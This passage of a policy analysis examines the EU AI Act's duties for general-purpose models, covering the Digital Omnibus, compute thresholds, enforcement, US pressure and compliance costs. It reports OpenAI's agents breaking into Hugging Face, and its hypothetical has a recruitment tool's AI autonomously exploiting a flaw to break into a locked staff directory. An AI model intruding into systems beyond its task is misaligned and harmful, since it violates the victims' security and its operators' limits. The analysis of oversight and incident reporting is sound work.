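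On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts replied with the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The signatories saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work, and they asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any change. They also warned that "targeted" amendments tend to grow, citing the EU's recent cuts to its sustainability laws.

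They blamed industry for much of the delay in writing technical standards, in reply to companies that wanted to postpone the high-risk rules. The reply had little bearing on Chapter V, because the standards bodies weren't working on a standard for general-purpose models.

### What a pause would have changed in 2026

A two-year pause would have moved the start of the duties to August 2027. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI would have had no duty under the AI Act to tell the Commission. The AI Office could still have sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn, but the companies could have ignored them without risking a fine.

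The public would still have heard about the attack, because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI then published its own account. California's reporting law was also in force, but companies send those reports to Californian authorities. The Commission would mainly have lost its right to a report and to answers about what the companies had not made public.

Rights holders would probably have lost more. Major developers published their first training summaries only as fines approached, so it seems unlikely that they would have published any during a pause.

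These are predictions about events that didn't happen. OpenAI might have reported the attack voluntarily, for example to keep good relations with the Commission. The timing of the summaries is firmer evidence because it shows what companies did.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission later reversed its refusal on the high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025, it published the Digital Omnibus Package, which included amendments to the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Four and a half months earlier, Regnier had called the August 2026 date for high-risk systems a legal deadline.

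*What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that Parliament and Council reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May 2026. They hurried because the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied in August, before the standards were finished. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to apply.

The hardest dispute was about AI in regulated products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Parliament wanted to move all of these sectors from the Act's main rules to separate product laws. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz lobbied other governments and the Commission for industry's position. Lawmakers moved only machinery, one of twelve sectors. Caroli writes that the left in Parliament concentrated on the new ban on sexual deepfakes. Neither dispute centred on Chapter V.

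The operative text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms how little of the regime for models changed:

| Provisions | What the Omnibus changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 51 to 55: classification and duties | Nothing | All of it |
| Article 56: codes of practice | Paragraph 6, on how the Commission assesses a code | The other paragraphs |
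| Articles 88 to 94: supervision of model providers | Nothing | All of it |
| Article 101: fines for model providers | Nothing | All of it |
| Article 111: products already on the market | Paragraph 2 on high-risk systems, and a new paragraph 4 on marking synthetic content | Paragraph 3, which gives older models until August 2027 |
| Article 113: starting dates | Dates for high-risk systems and the new bans | The date for Chapter V |

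The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, by 16 months, and Legal 500 notes that it is widely described as a postponement. But it gave Company A no extra time to document its model or assess its risks. The change to Article 56(6) removed the option of formally approving a code but didn't alter what A must do.

Some amendments outside Chapter V may even help the chapter work. Under the new Article 4a, A may use sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnic origin, to find and correct bias in its model when this is strictly necessary. A could, for example, check whether the model ranks CVs differently for different ethnic groups, though the article doesn't oblige it to. Civil society groups opposed this change because it allows companies to process more sensitive data.

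Another amendment strengthens the written agreement that A and B will need once B's recruitment tool counts as high-risk. Article 25(4) now expressly names suppliers of AI models, and under the Omnibus, breaches of this duty can lead to a fine.

Caroli concludes that the Act's core requirements remain substantively unchanged. That is accurate for Chapter V, where the duties for general-purpose models have barely changed. The requirements for high-risk systems are also largely the same, but they will apply 16 months later than planned, which delays protection for people such as job applicants. EDRi's warning about reopening the Act therefore proved right for those systems.

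### Covering fewer models

The attempt to drop binding rules for models failed in 2023, but it remained unsettled which models the rules should cover. In April 2025, Pinsent Masons reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model developed at a fraction of the usual cost, had prompted discussions in the Commission about how to classify models. The Commission has since kept the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

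A's 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's and New York's laws, the model would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk. A wouldn't have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. It also wouldn't have to evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents or protect the model from theft, unless the model matched the most advanced ones or the Commission designated it.

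Raising the threshold would reverse the burden of proof. At present, A has to show that its model is an exception. With the higher threshold, the Commission would have to find out what the model can do and show that it qualifies as a systemic-risk model, without first receiving A's risk report. It could ask for A's ordinary technical documentation, but it couldn't order tests for systemic risk until it had classified the model.

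If A published its model under a suitable open-source licence, it would now also be exempt from documenting the model for the authorities and informing companies like B. Yet anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards.

US state laws wouldn't fill this gap, because the model also falls below their thresholds. B could use the written agreement under Article 25(4), but only for a high-risk system and only from December 2027.

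Raising the threshold would exempt efficient models that are still highly capable. The argument for raising it is that it catches more and more models that aren't among the most advanced, but the Commission could instead give the providers of those models a simpler exemption procedure.

Parliament or Council can block a change to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Under the amended Article 97, either institution can also, at any time, revoke the Commission's power to change it. The threshold would then stay where it is unless lawmakers changed the Act itself, and models below it would gradually gain dangerous capabilities as training became more efficient.

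The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP is easier to change because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines. If the Commission raised it again, providers of some smaller models would probably stop publishing training summaries. They would take a legal risk, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model would stay the same and a court could still find that their models meet it.

### A thinner Code

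The Code has already lost some commitments, including one on investigating datasets collected by others. Providers still need a copyright policy, but rights holders have lost a specific check that the AI Office could have asked about.

The same would happen if a future Code dropped external testing. A could use its own staff for the tests, and the AI Office would have to argue that this fell short of the state of the art. The Office would also lose an independent set of results to compare with A's.

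The timing of incident reports would become less predictable if the Code no longer set deadlines. A provider would still have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it and the AI Office could disagree about whether that meant two days or three weeks. The provider might not have to report a cyberattack that caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

If the Code of Practice contained fewer commitments, providers would still have the same legal duties. But the AI Office checks signatories mainly against their commitments under the Code, so it would be less likely to ask them about a safeguard the Code didn't mention.

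The Commission would have to reject a Code it had already accepted before it could impose common rules in its place. If revisions removed one commitment at a time, the Commission might never reject it.

### Light enforcement and the July 2026 letter

Lenient enforcement would leave every duty in place but make each one easier to ignore. The list of crawled domains, for example, was missing from every training summary the AI Accountability Lab reviewed. If the AI Office never insists on these lists, rights holders will lose the information almost as surely as if lawmakers had deleted the requirement. Providers that publish complete summaries would also reveal more than competitors that don't.

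Shortly before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, July 2026). The signatories argued that the regime's credibility depends on imposing penalties in appropriate cases.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its small staff on the few providers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against putting all resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Both concerns are valid, but the same staff would have to address them, so work on cyberattacks leaves less time for checking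 copyright policies.

Touzet's period ends by early February 2027. So far, the AI Office has favoured dialogue, as it said it would. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that other EU bodies, including the European Data Protection Board, have called for strong enforcement.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. It also summarises a New York Times investigation that found fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation.

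According to Uuk, the AI Office's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered their incidents, how they had changed their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions are useful only if the AI Office acts on poor answers. The Commission has also proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, although they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

### Pressure from the US government

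The US government had already opposed the Code in 2025, while experts were still writing it. Pressure on EU digital rules grew in July 2026, when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. Soares reported that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

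That dispute wasn't about the AI Act, but many of the leading model providers are American too. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement of the AI rules as an attack on US commercial interests. The Commission would then have to weigh a fine for a model provider against possible tariffs on unrelated European goods.

There is no clear evidence that this threat has weakened enforcement of Chapter V. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to American companies a month after Trump's remarks and asked further questions in November. But information requests place little burden on companies, so a large fine or an order to withdraw a model would be a better test of whether the Commission can resist pressure.

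The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU hoped this would make a global agreement on AI easier. But Trump remains president, and his administration can still threaten trade measures.

### A dangerous capability with and without the duties

Suppose company B has a recruitment tool that runs on company A's 405-billion-parameter model and can check references by itself. In March 2027, the tool comes across another company's locked staff directory, finds a previously unknown software flaw and breaks in. A had stated in its latest report to the AI Office that the model couldn't do this without human help.

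With the duties in place, B can use the reporting channel that A must offer as a signatory of the Code. If B gives A convincing evidence on 1 March and the break-in is serious, A must send the AI Office a first report by 6 March. A must also reassess the model's risks, because its earlier conclusion no longer holds. If B asks for information it needs about the new capability, A normally has until 15 March to answer.

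The AI Office can compare the incident with A's earlier test results and require A to explain the difference. It can test the model, and if it finds good evidence of a systemic risk, it can tell A to improve its safeguards or restrict access. It can also ask other developers whether their models have the same ability. If A doesn't cooperate, B can file a formal complaint.

This might not prevent a second attack. A full set of tests could take weeks, and the AI Office might not have enough staff to start immediately. B would probably have to switch off the reference check in the meantime. But the authorities would know about the problem and could act on it.

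Without the duties, B could still email A, and A might fix the model quickly to avoid losing customers. But A could also keep the discovery to itself. Hundreds of other companies might then go on using the model without knowing that it could break into networks, and the AI Office might first learn about this ability from the press.

Other laws would cover only parts of the problem:

- Data protection law could require a report to a national authority if personal data had leaked, but that report would be about the data and not the model's abilities.
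- The Digital Services Act wouldn't reach the model inside B's tool. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, summarised by Uuk, explains that this law covers ChatGPT as a large search service but doesn't regulate how developers build or train models.
- The AI Office could investigate A's own chatbot as an AI system. Until the high-risk rules apply, though, it could mainly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules, which don't require A to assess hacking abilities.
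- California's and New York's safety laws wouldn't apply, because A's model is below their compute threshold.

A partial weakening would remove different pieces of the response:

| Situation | What B can get from A | What the AI Office learns | What the AI Office can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in force and enforced | Documentation and an answer within 14 days | A first report within five days, plus A's earlier test results | Question A, test the model and restrict it |
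| Duties postponed | Whatever its contract provides | What A, B or the press chooses to disclose | Ask questions that A can ignore |
| Threshold raised to 10^26 FLOP | Documentation, unless the model is open-source | Possibly nothing until someone complains | Request documentation, then try to designate the model |
| Code without deadlines or outside tests | Documentation, but no fixed date for an answer | A report if the harm meets the Act's definition, with no fixed deadline | Use the same legal powers with less evidence |
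| Duties in force but weakly enforced | The same rights on paper | Whatever A decides to report | Use powers that A doesn't expect it to use |

Postponing the duties would do the most damage in this case because it would remove both B's rights and the AI Office's powers. A higher threshold would be almost as serious for the AI Office. Weak enforcement would be the easiest to reverse, since officials could start using their powers at any time.

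### Costs and competitiveness

Those who want to ease the duties are right that they cost money. A needs people to test the model, write reports, secure its computers and deal with the AI Office. It may pass the cost on to B, or spend less on improving the model.

The business leaders' letter contained no estimate of these costs, but a rough calculation can show their scale. Suppose A employs 20 people for a month to test its 405-billion-parameter model, at €150,000 a year each, for a total of €250,000. Training the model took about 21 million chip-hours, which would cost around €43 million at €2 an hour, so the testers' pay would add about 0.6% to the training cost.

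The real total would be higher, because this estimate leaves out computing power for the tests, outside evaluators, lawyers and security. Protecting a model from well-funded thieves could cost far more than testing it. But a company with such a valuable model would need good security anyway, so only part of that expense is due to the Act.

Some compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the company, which is a concern for small developers. A start-up with only one model still needs someone who understands the rules. Chapter V partly addresses this by reserving the expensive duties for models with systemic risk. Small developers have also published early training summaries, which suggests that they can afford at least that duty.

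Not all small companies asked for the same relief as large ones. The *Joint Letter* from the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, called for a delay to the high-risk rules because the standards weren't ready. Soares reported that the association criticised Europe's "silence" after the attack on Hugging Face.

Legal uncertainty is a stronger argument for a pause than cost. Providers still can't be sure when modifying a model makes a company a new provider, whether an internal model counts as being on the market, or which incidents count as serious. Anna-Lena Kempf of Pinsent Masons pointed out in July 2025 that every new law starts with some uncertainty and that there were no court decisions yet to resolve it. A pause would have postponed those decisions. Clearer guidelines would help companies sooner, without suspending the duties they already understand.

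The duties could also delay products in Europe. If A started its risk tests only after training finished, the Code's norm of 20 business days would delay the launch by about four weeks. A can shorten this delay by testing earlier versions during training and assessing several risks at once. A could also release the model in the US first, which would leave B working with an older model than its American competitors.

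A developer might decide to avoid the EU altogether. This counts against Chapter V only if the chapter is known to be the reason, because data protection and competition law can also delay a launch. The business leaders' letter warned of harm to competitiveness, but it included no measurement of that harm and no example of a product that companies had withheld because of the duties for models.

The duties apply equally to American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so they don't give those companies an advantage there. European developers are still more exposed to the duties because they can't easily give up their home market. If the EU alone imposed expensive rules, European developers might have less money to compete elsewhere.

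According to Uuk, Virkkunen replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. That is plausible for a bank or hospital that wants to know what a model can do before using it. But it is a prediction, and neither the supporters nor the opponents of a pause quantified it in their letters. EDRi's signatories asked for evidence before any deregulation but didn't estimate how much a delay would harm the public.

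### Proposals since August 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a formal proposal to postpone or cut Articles 51 to 55. The recent proposals on AI pull in different directions:

- Members of the European Parliament have suggested adding rules on liability to fill gaps in the Act, according to Uuk. Such rules could help people who suffer harm, whom Chapter V largely leaves to other laws.
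- The open letter of November, which called for full enforcement, also argued that this would benefit European companies, as Uuk reports.
- A blueprint for industrial AI, which von der Leyen received on 30 November, lists simpler regulations as one of four conditions for success, alongside data sharing, certification of AI models and financing. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) doesn't specify which regulations this means.

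Alongside the Digital Omnibus, the Commission published a separate proposal to simplify EU data law. Caroli explains that this proposal would narrow the definition of personal data and recognise AI training as a legitimate interest, one of the legal grounds for processing such data. A could then use more personal data to train its models. It would still have to describe its data sources in a training summary, but the people whose data it used would have less power to object.
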